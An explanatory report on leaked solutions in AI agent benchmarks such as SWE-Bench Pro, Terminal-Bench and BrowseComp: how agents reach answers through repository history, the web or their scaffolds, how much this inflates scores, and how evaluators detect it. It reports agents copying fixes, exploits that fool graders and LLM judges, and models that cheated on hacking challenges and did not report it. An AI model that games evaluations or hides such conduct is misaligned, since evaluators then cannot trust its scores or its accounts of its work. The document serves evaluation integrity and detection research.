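OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about Pro tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could produce a complete reference patch from memory. But the original Pro images still included the later commits, so a model could read the fix in its container even if it had memorised nothing about the task.

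### The agent's own package

Developers who submit an agent to a public leaderboard supply its scaffold, and they can put solutions in it. The Terminal-Bench team published a notice describing several problems of this kind on its leaderboards, with the developers' explanations where it had any.

The most serious case concerns OB-1, an OpenBlock agent whose developers stored encrypted solutions in its compiled binary. The Terminal-Bench team removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. The removal notice includes no explanation for the solutions. OpenBlock had previously broken the rules by changing the time limits in a submission to the first version of the benchmark. According to the notice, the company claimed it hadn't known this was cheating, and it soon resubmitted.

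Encrypting the solutions makes an accident less plausible, because it hides them from anyone who inspects the program. The notice omits details that would help in judging the case, such as how many tasks the solutions covered and what form they took. A complete script for each task would have helped the agent far more than a few expected outputs.

Pilot, an agent from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests as part of its set-up. QuantFlow said it had adapted code from its internal testing system for the official submission and accidentally left in the upload step. That is plausible, since a developer who checks an agent internally has good reason to copy the tests. The Terminal-Bench team removed Pilot and invited QuantFlow to submit again. Even without the solution, an agent that can read the tests knows exactly what the grader will check, and it can sometimes write code that satisfies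 only those checks.

ForgeCode's agent begins a task by writing AGENTS.md, a file that commonly holds instructions for a coding agent. In multiple runs, the agent downloaded the task's solution from the internet and included it in that file. The Terminal-Bench team changed those runs' scores to zero but, unlike in the other cases, doesn't mention removing the whole submission. The team reports no explanation from ForgeCode's developers.

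The penalties differ because the team distinguishes cheating from reward hacking. Under its rules, cheating is when the submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, and the team removes the submission. Reward hacking is when the model exploits a loophole by itself, and the submission loses only the affected run. The team lists ForgeCode under cheating but gave it the penalty for reward hacking. The case has features of both, because the agent itself found the solutions online, but did so while preparing instructions, a step its developers had built in. It is unclear from the notice whether the developers intended that step to search for solutions.

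The definition of cheating also does not include intent. Anyone who had submitted τ-bench's few-shot agent under these rules would have broken them, perhaps unknowingly.

### What the model has to do

A model that searches a project's history or downloads an answer leaves a record, and a different model might not have tried. When the solution is in the prompt or an error message, every model receives it, and the transcript may contain nothing unusual apart from the leaked text. The table separates the known cases by whether the model looked for the solution or was given it.

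| How the model gets the solution | Route | Cases | What leaked | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must seek it out | Task files | Cybench, WebArena | Gold answers | Agents able to open the file |
| Must seek it out | Leftover copies of code | CodeWorld, FeatureBench | Working code | Agents with access to the project's folders |
| Must seek it out | Repository history | SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro | Patches, sometimes tests | Agents with a command line |
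| Must seek it out | Public hosting | GAIA, OSWorld, Cybench write-ups, GitHub | Gold answers, reference files, walkthroughs, patches | Agents with internet access |
| Handed to it | Feedback and metadata | 60 of the Avalon-M1 training environments | Gold answers, rubrics or names of hidden tests | Every agent that triggered the message |
| Handed to it | Instructions | Canedo's recipe tasks, 22 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Gold answers, details of patches or tests | Every agent given the task |
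| Handed to it | Few-shot prompt | τ-bench's few-shot agent | Test examples of unknown length | The model in that scaffold |
| Scaffold fetches it, then hands it over | Agent's own package | ForgeCode | Solutions copied from the internet | The model in that scaffold |
| Not clear from the notice | Agent's own package | OB-1, Pilot | Encrypted solutions (OB-1), tests (Pilot) | The submitted agent |

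## How much can leaked solutions raise a score?

The effect of a leak depends on how many tasks have a solution the model can access, how often the model uses it, and how often the model would have failed without it. When researchers removed the solutions and repeated the evaluation, the results ranged from no detectable change in score to a drop of about 21 percentage points.

### A simple formula

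Let s be the model's true success rate, f the share of tasks with a reachable solution, and u the chance that the model uses a solution it can reach. The model then uses a leak on a share f·u of the tasks and passes all of them. It works honestly on the rest and passes a share s of those. The observed score is

f·u + (1 − f·u)·s = s + f·u·(1 − s).

Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks without leaks, 30% of the tasks have a leaked solution it can reach, and it uses half of those solutions. Its observed score is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.49. The model used a leak on 15% of the tasks, but its score rose by only 9 percentage points because it would have solved 40% of those tasks anyway.

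A strong model has less to gain because of the factor 1 − s. With the same f and u, a model with a true success rate of 90% would gain only 1.5 points. The formula also lowers the 10-point limit for τ-bench's few-shot agent with five random examples. There, f·u is at most 0.10, so a model with a true success rate of 50% would gain at most 5 points on average.

The formula assumes that leaked tasks are of average difficulty and that a used solution always succeeds, but neither is guaranteed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave medical exam questions to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web for answers. When the agent retrieved a page with both the question and its answer, it got 97.5% of 324 questions right on the benchmark MedMCQA, but only 16 of 22 on the harder MedXpertQA. Some websites list the answer options in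 a different order, which can mislead an agent that copies the letter.

A more general version drops both assumptions. If the model uses a leak on a share p of the tasks, the inflation is p × (a − b), where a and b are its success rates on those tasks with and without the leak. The transcripts and scores from an ordinary evaluation can supply p and a, but finding b takes another experiment.

### The sanitised run

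A sanitised run repeats an evaluation on the same tasks with the suspected source of solutions removed. The model, scaffold, prompt and time limits should stay the same. This paired experiment compares each task with itself, so a difference in difficulty between leaked and clean tasks can't distort the result.

However, language models are partly random, so scores vary even when the same evaluation is repeated. On a benchmark of 731 tasks, a model with a 50% success rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points in one run, and the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.6 points. A single pair of runs would therefore occasionally show a fall of 5 points with no leak. Five runs in each condition reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.2 points. These are upper estimates, because tasks that the model always or never solves add no noise. Evaluators can measure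 the noise directly by running the original version several times and comparing the scores.

They also need to check that the solutions are really gone. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a paper on code search for agents, warns that deleting the labels that point to later commits is not enough, since an agent can still open a commit by its identifier. The researchers deleted the later commits and cancelled any run in which a check found one left. When they audited 386 transcripts, they found five more leaks, in which the agent had opened an older commit that touched the same file as the fix. They couldn't remove those commits without changing the task.

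### Removing later commits

*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of leaked solutions. The team, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, ran 13 commercial models on the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, first in the original container images, where the project history extends past the bug fix, and then in images without the later commits. In both conditions, the files the agents had to edit were the same and the agents had no internet access. Each model attempted every task five times.

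The table shows the six models with the most informative results. Its last column gives the share of tasks on which a model displayed the developers' fix with one particular Git command and then passed.

| Model | Original images | Sanitised images | Fall in points | Displayed the fix and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 4.3% |
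| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 1.1 | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 0.2% |

The other seven models' scores changed by at most 0.6 points in either direction. Each original score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.6 points, so the interval for a difference between two scores is roughly ±2.3 points. Only the first three falls are clearly larger than that.

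GPT-5.4 displayed the fix on more tasks than it lost, presumably because it could have solved some of them without help. Opus 4.6 lost more tasks than the last column counts. That column misses cases where an agent finds the fix with other commands, or in a neighbouring commit that contains the same change.

Drops this large can change a paper's conclusions. Gupta and colleagues report that, on the original images, their scaffold beat the developers' published scores for Opus 4.6 (53.4%) and GPT-5.4 (57.7%). On the sanitised images, it scored below both. We can't tell which comparison is fairer, because the developers' scores may also be inflated by leakage.

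Gupta and colleagues also tested four open Qwen models. Qwen3-Coder Next had the largest fall in the study, 14.4 points, from 57.8% on the original images to 43.4% on the sanitised ones. The other three models' scores changed by less than 2 points.

A third condition, for the Qwen models only, used a prompt that required the agent to read the project history before editing any file. With its normal prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored 49.7% on the sanitised images and 51.4% on the original ones. With the new prompt, it scored 66.8% on the original images. The same solutions were available under both prompts, so the new prompt raised u in the formula and left f unchanged. Some of the gain may be legitimate, though, because the prompt also sent the agent to older commits, which can explain why the code looks as it does. No run combined the new prompt with a sanitised history.

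*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. The researchers ran eight models with the agent OpenClaw before and after removing later commits. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. They ran each configuration only once. With 300 tasks and a success rate around 75%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the fall for Qwen 3.6-flash could easily be chance. The results are more convincing together, because none of the eight models improved. If removing the commits had no effect, a result like this would happen about once in 256 experiments, or slightly more often allowing for ties.

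The jump that Adams and colleagues noticed at Poolside is much weaker evidence of how much leaked solutions can raise a score. Over one weekend, the SWE-Bench Pro score of their model, Laguna M.1, rose by 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks didn't jump. But the model was still in training and had changed over the weekend, so some of the rise may have been real progress. Adams and colleagues don't give a score from after the repair, which would have helped to separate that progress from the effect of the leak.

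### Closing history and the internet together

In a stricter test at Cursor, Jain replaced each project's whole history with a single commit and blocked the network, except for approved services that supply software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Scores fell less on SWE-bench Multilingual, by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 7.5 for Composer, but the ranking still changed. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists, Composer dropped from ninth in the standard set-up to last in the strict one. GPT-5.4 at its highest listed setting was level with Composer at 79% in the standard set-up and led it by 3.6 points in the strict one.

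Cursor sells Composer in competition with the other models, and to its credit, it reported a larger drop on SWE-Bench Pro for Composer than for any other model. But Cursor also recommends its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code, and large leaks in public benchmarks strengthen the case for using CursorBench.

Jain closed both routes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drops in score. The web probably mattered more for Opus 4.8, because Jain reviewed its transcripts and found far more lookups there than in the project history. Jain doesn't give this breakdown for Composer.

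The results for Opus 4.6 are harder to reconcile. Its score fell by 6.9 points in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues but by less than 1 point in Jain's experiment on SWE-Bench Pro, even though Jain closed more routes. The two teams used different scaffolds and prompts, and either could change how often a model reads the history. So we can't correct a published score by subtracting a gap measured in another set-up.

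### Blocking answers on the web

The effect on question-answering benchmarks has mostly been smaller. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). It counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. This happened on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% in GPQA.

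When Han and colleagues reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If the 15% means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. Half a point can still matter, because the leading models' scores are sometimes close.

Han and colleagues' GPQA results show why it is important to test the same questions with and without access to the leak. The agents did no better on contaminated GPQA questions than on clean ones, but when Hugging Face was blocked, the agent Sonar Deep Research did worse on the questions where it had found a copy. The first comparison missed this effect, probably because the two groups of questions weren't equally difficult.

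The same problem affects the estimate by Wang, Zhang and colleagues that web leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure seems to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% after excluding those flagged because its searches had returned suspicious web addresses. The researchers assume that the flagged questions are about as difficult as the rest, and they didn't rerun them with the leak blocked. By the same method, the leak would have lowered the agent's score on another benchmark, MedQA.

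*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of five open models on the leaked questions, with and without safeguards. The questions apparently came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The safeguards blocked sites known to host benchmarks, filtered out searches and results that named a benchmark, and restricted access to local files.

| Model | Share of runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, no safeguards | Accuracy with safeguards | Fall in overall score |
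|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |

These columns correspond to p, a and b in the general formula. For Agents-A1, 0.112 × (91.6 − 46.5) gives 5.1 points, which equals the fall in its overall score. For the other four, the formula is within 0.2 points of the actual fall. This match suggests that the safeguards did little harm on the remaining questions, but it would also appear if Pang and colleagues had rerun only the leaked questions.

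The table also shows that leaked tasks can be harder or easier than average. With safeguards, Agents-A1 solved 46.5% of the questions on which it had used a leak, compared with about 60% of the others. Perhaps it searched for the benchmark after an ordinary search had failed. BigBang-V1, by contrast, solved 75% of the leaked questions and 69% of the rest.

Pang and colleagues were also promoting their own agent, which they compare with such models. They apply the safeguards to it but don't report its leakage rate, so we can't tell how it would have behaved without the safeguards.

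### What else changes when a leak is closed

A restriction that blocks leaked solutions can also remove legitimate help, so the fall in score can reflect both. Han and colleagues tested this by varying how much of the web their agents could reach. Without any search, Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to about a third of its normal level, while blocking only Hugging Face caused a modest drop. Attributing the entire drop without search to leakage would have greatly overstated the effect of leakage.

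When the search was limited to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with normal search but well above those without search. Some of the newer pages probably contained leaked answers, but others may have been ordinary recent sources. The filter relied on the date recorded for each page, so it may have let some newer pages through.

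Coding agents also use the web legitimately. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes evaluations in which the agents couldn't fetch web pages. The paper acknowledges that these agents couldn't see the images or discussions linked in some bug reports, so blocking web access removed part of the task description along with any leaked fix.

Restrictions can also break tools. When Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, they found that the software that sets up agents and grades their work needed it to install packages. If an agent fails because a package didn't install, the leak looks larger than it is. To prevent this, Jain allowed access to approved package services, but describes the control as best-effort.

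The measured effect can also be too small if the agent switches to another route to the solution that is still open. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that this can happen with web search and project history. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem by disabling internet access throughout.

Sanitising a run doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching or opening any files. They attribute this to the model's broad knowledge, but memorised answers would produce the same result. Either way, those questions inflate the score as a measure of search ability, both before and after the safeguards.

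Evaluators could separate the effect of a leak from the side effects of closing it by adding tasks with no solution in the history or online. If the restrictions also lowered scores on those tasks, evaluators could subtract that drop from the drop on the original tasks. None of these experiments did this.

### Why a small fall can hide a lot of copying

Jain's review found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful SWE-Bench Pro runs, yet closing the leaks lowered its score by only 14.1 points. These figures are compatible because the 63% includes runs in which the model could have succeeded without the fix, and the 14.1-point drop is an estimate of only the successes that depended on it.

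The simple formula accounts for nearly all of the difference. The model passed 87.1% of the tasks and had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, or about 55% of all tasks. If those tasks were of average difficulty, it could have solved 73% of them, its success rate in the strict set-up, without the fix. The other 27% would have depended on the leak, which adds about 15 points to the score (27% of 55%). The agreement may be partly luck, because the measured fall includes any side effects of the restrictions and the 63% depends on a language model's judgement.

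For the same reason, an evaluator can't find the true score by counting every leaked success as a failure. Doing that to Opus 4.8 would have reduced its score to about 32%, far below the 73% it achieved when it had to work without the fix. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* does something similar for agents whose access to the history can't be fully disabled. It marks a successful run as failed if the agent used either of two common commands for reading the history. This is a reasonable deterrent, but the resulting score is a lower limit on ability, and the rule penalises agents that only looked at older commits.

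Copying can have little effect on a model's score if the model already does almost perfectly without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 MedQA questions to Google's Gemini Deep Research and found that it had visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so copying could have added at most 3 points.

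## How is leakage found?

Evaluators can look for leaked solutions before a run by searching everything the agent will be able to read, or afterwards by examining the logs. Searching beforehand takes little effort and can prevent a wasted evaluation, but it can't show whether a model would use a leaked solution. The logs record what the model did, although some leaks leave nothing in them that looks unusual.

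### Searching before a run

The search starts with a list of everything the agent can reach. Evaluators can compile it most safely by starting a real task, opening the container with the agent's permissions, listing its files (including hidden folders and old commits), and testing which web addresses respond. They also save the prompt exactly as the scaffold sends it, because a few-shot agent adds its examples only when it assembles the prompt. It also helps to make a few deliberately wrong submissions, since the answers that Zarov and colleagues found in error messages appear only after a failure.

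The evaluator then searches this material for gold answers, names of hidden tests, task identifiers and fragments of the reference steps. Wang and colleagues, who built the WebArena exploit from leaked answers, list warning signs such as task files with fields called "answer", "expected" or "gold" that the agent can see, answer data in the agent's container image, and gold files on public sites that require no login.

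Searching for the answer itself works well when the answer is long and unusual, like the flag in a hacking challenge. It works badly for WebArena, where some answers are "2" or "Yes" and would match thousands of harmless files. A text search also misses encrypted solutions, such as those in the OB-1 agent.

An agent can sometimes reconstruct the answer without finding it in a file. Wang and colleagues found this problem in MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. The benchmark's makers split each competition's public data into training and test sets with a fixed random seed. An agent with internet access could download the original data, repeat the split and recover the test labels, even if file permissions kept it from opening the answer file.

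### Comparing demonstrations with the test set

Checking a few-shot agent also requires comparing its demonstrations with the test set, and a single comparison isn't enough. To see why, suppose task 12 of an airline benchmark has the request "Please move reservation K7Q2ZD to flight F118 on 14 May and add one bag." Its reference actions are update_flights(K7Q2ZD, F118, 14 May) and update_bags(K7Q2ZD, 1).

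The demonstration file has six records. The evaluator compares each with task 12 by task number, by normalised text (the request in lower case, without punctuation or extra spaces) and by the sequence of actions with their arguments.

| Record in the demonstration file | Same number | Same text | Same actions | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exact copy of task 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: copy with a new number and different capitals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
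| C: copy with a new number and a reworded request | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: like C, but with a sentence describing the final booking instead of the actions | No | No | No | Yes |
| E: an unrelated task 12 from a separate training set | Yes | No | No | No |
| F: another customer's request for the same kind of change | No | No | No | Needs judgement |

Task numbers are the easiest to compare, but the comparison fails if someone has renumbered the records. It also falsely flags record E, because the training set has its own numbering.

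Comparing the text catches the renumbered copy but not the reworded one. Counting shared three-word sequences is a looser comparison, but it doesn't solve this. The test request contains 12 such sequences. Record C, the reworded copy, might say, "I'd like to fly on F118 on 14 May instead. My booking is K7Q2ZD, and I have one bag to add." That shares only two of the 12. Record F, from another customer, might say, "Please move reservation M3T9WX to flight F204 on 2 June and add one bag." That shares three, although it contains neither the test's reservation nor its new flight. Any threshold low enough to catch the reworded copy would also flag the other customer's request.

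Comparing the actions catches record C, but the evaluator has to prepare the data first. Full transcripts contain steps that the reference leaves out, so the evaluator should remove read-only calls before comparing. Dates need a common format. Tasks with no reference actions need separate treatment, because their empty action lists would all match each other.

None of the three comparisons catches record D, which states the gold answer in a sentence. A search for K7Q2ZD and F118 in the same record would find it. Record F shows which tools to use and in what order, though it isn't a copy. A comparison of tool names alone would flag it, along with every legitimate demonstration of a flight change, so a person has to decide how much it reveals.

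### Testing whether a flaw affects the score

Finding a reachable solution doesn't show that an agent could use it to score points. BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, tests this by directing a coding agent through a three-stage attempt to hack the benchmark.

In the reconnaissance stage, the agent reads the benchmark's code to find out how an evaluation starts, where the grader gets its answers, and which parts of the grader's input the tested model can influence. It also lists every task and the file that defines it.

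The agent then scans for eight classes of flaw. One class, "answers shipped with the test", covers reference solutions that the model can reach. Most of the others are problems with the grader, such as running it in the model's own container. The agent records each flaw's location, its severity and the tasks it affects.

In the last stage, the agent writes an exploit to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks, and the score it achieves is the proof that the flaw matters. The exploit has to start the evaluation the official way, with an ordinary scaffold, and it can't alter the benchmark beforehand.

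Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. The flaws are concentrated in four of their eight classes, including answers shipped with the test. Leaked answers were a major flaw in two benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-bench. For a few Terminal-Bench tasks, the repairs included keeping the oracle solution out of the files used to build the container image.

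The figure of 219 flaws should be treated with some caution, because a language model identified them by reading the code, and Wang and colleagues don't report checking each one manually. The exploits are stronger evidence, but they can also overstate a leak. On WebArena, a program replaced the tested model. Some WebArena tasks use a second language model to judge the answer, and the program also intercepted those requests and declared its own answers correct. A real model couldn't do that, so the perfect score on all 812 tasks doesn't show how much the leaked answers alone would raise a model's score.

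Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some exploits may be hard for a model to devise. An evaluator who finds that a benchmark can be exploited should repair it and check the logs of earlier runs before discounting their scores.

### The repair loop

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks. A second coding agent patches the flaws behind an exploit, then BenchJack attacks the patched version. The cycle continues until BenchJack finds no working exploit or the remaining flaws can't be fixed without redesigning the benchmark.

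One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack could look for new ones, the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Hackable tasks before repair | After one round of patches and a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |
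| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |

Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four benchmarks and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Only a third of AgentBench's tasks were hackable at the start, so Wang and colleagues' description of a fall from near 100% is inaccurate for that benchmark.

Wang and colleagues chose these four benchmarks for further rounds because the first patches had worked. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, BenchJack could still hack 400 of 500 tasks after the first round. They attribute the difference to the benchmarks' design. Patches tended to hold when the grader read data produced outside the agent's container or process, and to fail when the grader and agent shared a container or process.

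Patches to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, but BenchJack still hacked 74 of 75 competitions. It matched row identifiers in the test data with the original Kaggle files, which include the labels, and this worked even though the data had been split at random.

Even a result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Claude Code ran both the attacks and the repairs, so both probably had some of the same blind spots. A different model, or a person, might find an exploit that both missed.

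### Reading the logs after a run

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that an agent's transcript contains the task instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' results. A language-model judge such as Docent checks each transcript against a written rubric. People review some of its flags, rewrite the rubric where it was wrong, and rerun the judge. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute that covers this process, from preparing the logs to validating the judge.

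CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it had three language models review each one (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Their rubric covered the benchmark's known risks, with an "other" category for anything unexpected. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

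The reviewers also saw the original score and the intended solution, such as the reference patch. CAISI explains in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that this made them significantly more reliable. Without the solution, they often raised false alarms on hacking challenges, where organisers hide flags in many ways. A packaged solution is therefore useful to reviewers, even though it would spoil the evaluation if the agent had access to it.

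To avoid missing whole types of behaviour, CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much and then reduced the false alarms. One early rule flagged any internet search, and another flagged any success that differed from the expected solution. The second rule is useful against agents that fool the grader, but it would miss copying, because a copied patch looks just like the expected solution.

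Hamin and Edelman report that, in CAISI's search, agents passed by finding a solution in at least 0.3% of Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. The highest rate, 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, came from agents crashing a server by brute force instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, and did not involve leaked solutions.

These rates pool several models, which hides differences between them. Both SWE-bench Verified cases came from o3, so o3's rate was 0.4%. Adding more models that never look up solutions would lower the pooled rate without making o3's results more trustworthy.

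The rates are also lower bounds. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, which removes false alarms but can't recover cases the reviewers missed. The averaging rule may also have hidden some cases. If a reviewer that reports nothing counts as zero, a case that only one reviewer flags, with full confidence, averages 3.3 and goes unreported.

Public logs let outsiders repeat the search when someone discovers a new leakage route. CAISI cites SWE-bench, whose maintainers host transcripts of leaderboard submissions. When the leak through later commits became known, other people could assess its effect on earlier results.

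### How reliable are the judges?

A judge can fail by flagging honest runs or by missing real leaks. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real leaks that it flags. Kapoor and colleagues measured Docent's precision by manually checking flagged transcripts, with one rubric on each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the rubric looked for | Flags checked | Precision |
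|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | Final answers that broke an instruction | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Agents checking their results | 31 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench airline | A wrong argument in the final tool call | 36 | 0.94 |

None of these rubrics concerned cheating or leaked solutions, so the results show only that Docent can apply a clear rubric to long transcripts. Spotting a wrong payment method may be easier than recognising that an answer came from a source the agent shouldn't have used. Kapoor and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge on AssistantBench. The two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82), but both could have missed the same problems.

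Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure recall, because finding the leaks a judge missed means reading long transcripts that it didn't flag. A judge can have high precision but low recall. If 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain leaks, and a judge flags 20 transcripts, 19 of them correctly, its precision is 95% but its recall is 38%.

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help only if leaks were fairly common. If a sample of 100 contains no leaks, the true rate among unflagged transcripts could still be about 3%, ten times the rate CAISI found on Cybench. Evaluators could learn more by planting known solutions in copies of real transcripts and counting how many the judge finds.

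*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test set for measuring how well judges detect reward hacks. It has 517 coding transcripts, of which 249 are honest and 268 contain at least one reward hack. There are 54 kinds of hack, only some of which involve leaked information. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. The best judge, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 63% when it compared several transcripts and 45% when it read them one at a time.

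Deshpande and colleagues define detection rate as a macro F1 score, which averages performance on hacked and honest transcripts and counts both misses and false alarms. They nevertheless describe the 63% as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 detected. With TRACE's mix of transcripts, a judge could score 63% by catching 35% of the hacks with no false alarms, or by catching 90% while flagging 60% of the honest transcripts. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the result for single transcripts is no better than chance.

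TRACE is probably harder than many real searches for leaks. An agent that downloads the fix from GitHub leaves a command that a judge can hardly miss, whereas detecting the hacks in TRACE often requires judging whether code is a reasonable solution. The results still give evaluators good reason not to assume an unflagged transcript is clean.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that judges should read transcripts in groups. An unusual file access is easier to notice next to several runs of ordinary work. They cite Stein and colleagues, the DebugML team behind the search method Meerkat, who similarly found that many failures can be detected only across a collection of transcripts.

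Grouping works less well when the leak affects every run. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges did better when more of the transcripts in a group were honest. If a scaffold puts the same test solutions in every prompt, judges have no clean transcripts for comparison, and the leaked text looks like a normal part of the set-up.

### What a judge can miss

An agent that is given a solution in its prompt can use it without doing anything that looks suspicious in the transcript. To book a flight, for example, it makes the same tool call as an agent that hasn't seen the solution. A rubric that covers only searches, downloads and opened files would therefore miss the leak in τ-bench's few-shot agent. HAL's rubric did mention leaked answers, but a judge also needs the test set's solutions to recognise that a demonstration contains one.

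A simple program can search each transcript for the task's reference actions or gold answer and check whether they appear in the prompt or a tool result before the agent produces them. The order matters because a successful agent often writes the reference action itself. The program also needs logs that separate the agent's actions from the grader's gold actions. HAL's public airline records mix the two, so they would cause many false alarms.

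Judges find mainly what their rubrics describe. CAISI's "other" category reduces this problem, but a reviewer still has to recognise a new trick as cheating. A rubric can also fail to distinguish seeing a solution from using it. Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases in which AssistantBench agents found a gold answer online. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in a copy of the benchmark and continued without it, and in another, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a research paper but did not use it. A rubric should record separately whether the agent saw the solution and whether its success depended on it, because an evaluator needs to know about the exposure even when the agent succeeded without the solution.

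A model's own account of how it solved a task is weak evidence. The UK AI Security Institute tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking challenges, and all of them tried to cheat. According to the news site CyberScoop, the institute found that the models didn't reliably report these attempts when asked and often didn't mention them in their reasoning. A judge should therefore check the commands an agent ran and the text it received, even when its commentary describes an ordinary solution.

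### Clues in the scores and solutions

A sudden jump in scores on one benchmark but not on similar ones is also a reason to read the transcripts. Such a jump led Adams and colleagues to the leak in SWE-Bench Pro. A jump alone doesn't prove leakage, since real progress or chance can cause one too.

A solution nearly identical to the reference is also worth checking, but the similarity is weaker evidence of leakage when few correct solutions exist. In Mia Li's task, every agent that books the right flights has to make almost the same call as the reference. Many bug fixes change only one line, and two programmers may well write the same line. A 40-line patch with the reference's variable names and comments is much less likely to be a coincidence.

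Even then, the model could have memorised the patch in training. The transcript can help distinguish memorisation from leakage during the run. If the patch appeared in a tool result before the agent wrote it, the solution leaked during the run. If no tool result contained it and the log is complete, memorisation is more likely.

Wrong answer keys offer a more specific test. In one τ²-bench task, the customer's flights cost $708, but the grader required the text "1628". An agent that gives that figure may have seen the key, or it may have misread the request the same way the annotator did. If an agent reproduced several wrong keys on unrelated tasks, coincidence would be unlikely.

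## What can a comparison of public and private tasks show?

An evaluator can compare scores on public and private tasks without knowing what a leaked solution looks like, whereas searching files or logs requires a rough idea. If solutions are available only for a benchmark's released tasks, a model that copies them should do better on those tasks than on the ones the maintainers withhold. The public–private gap is the model's score on the public split minus its score on the private split. Chance or harder private tasks can also produce a gap, and some leaks produce none.

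### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose a model passes a share p₁ of n₁ public tasks and a share p₂ of n₂ private tasks. The standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

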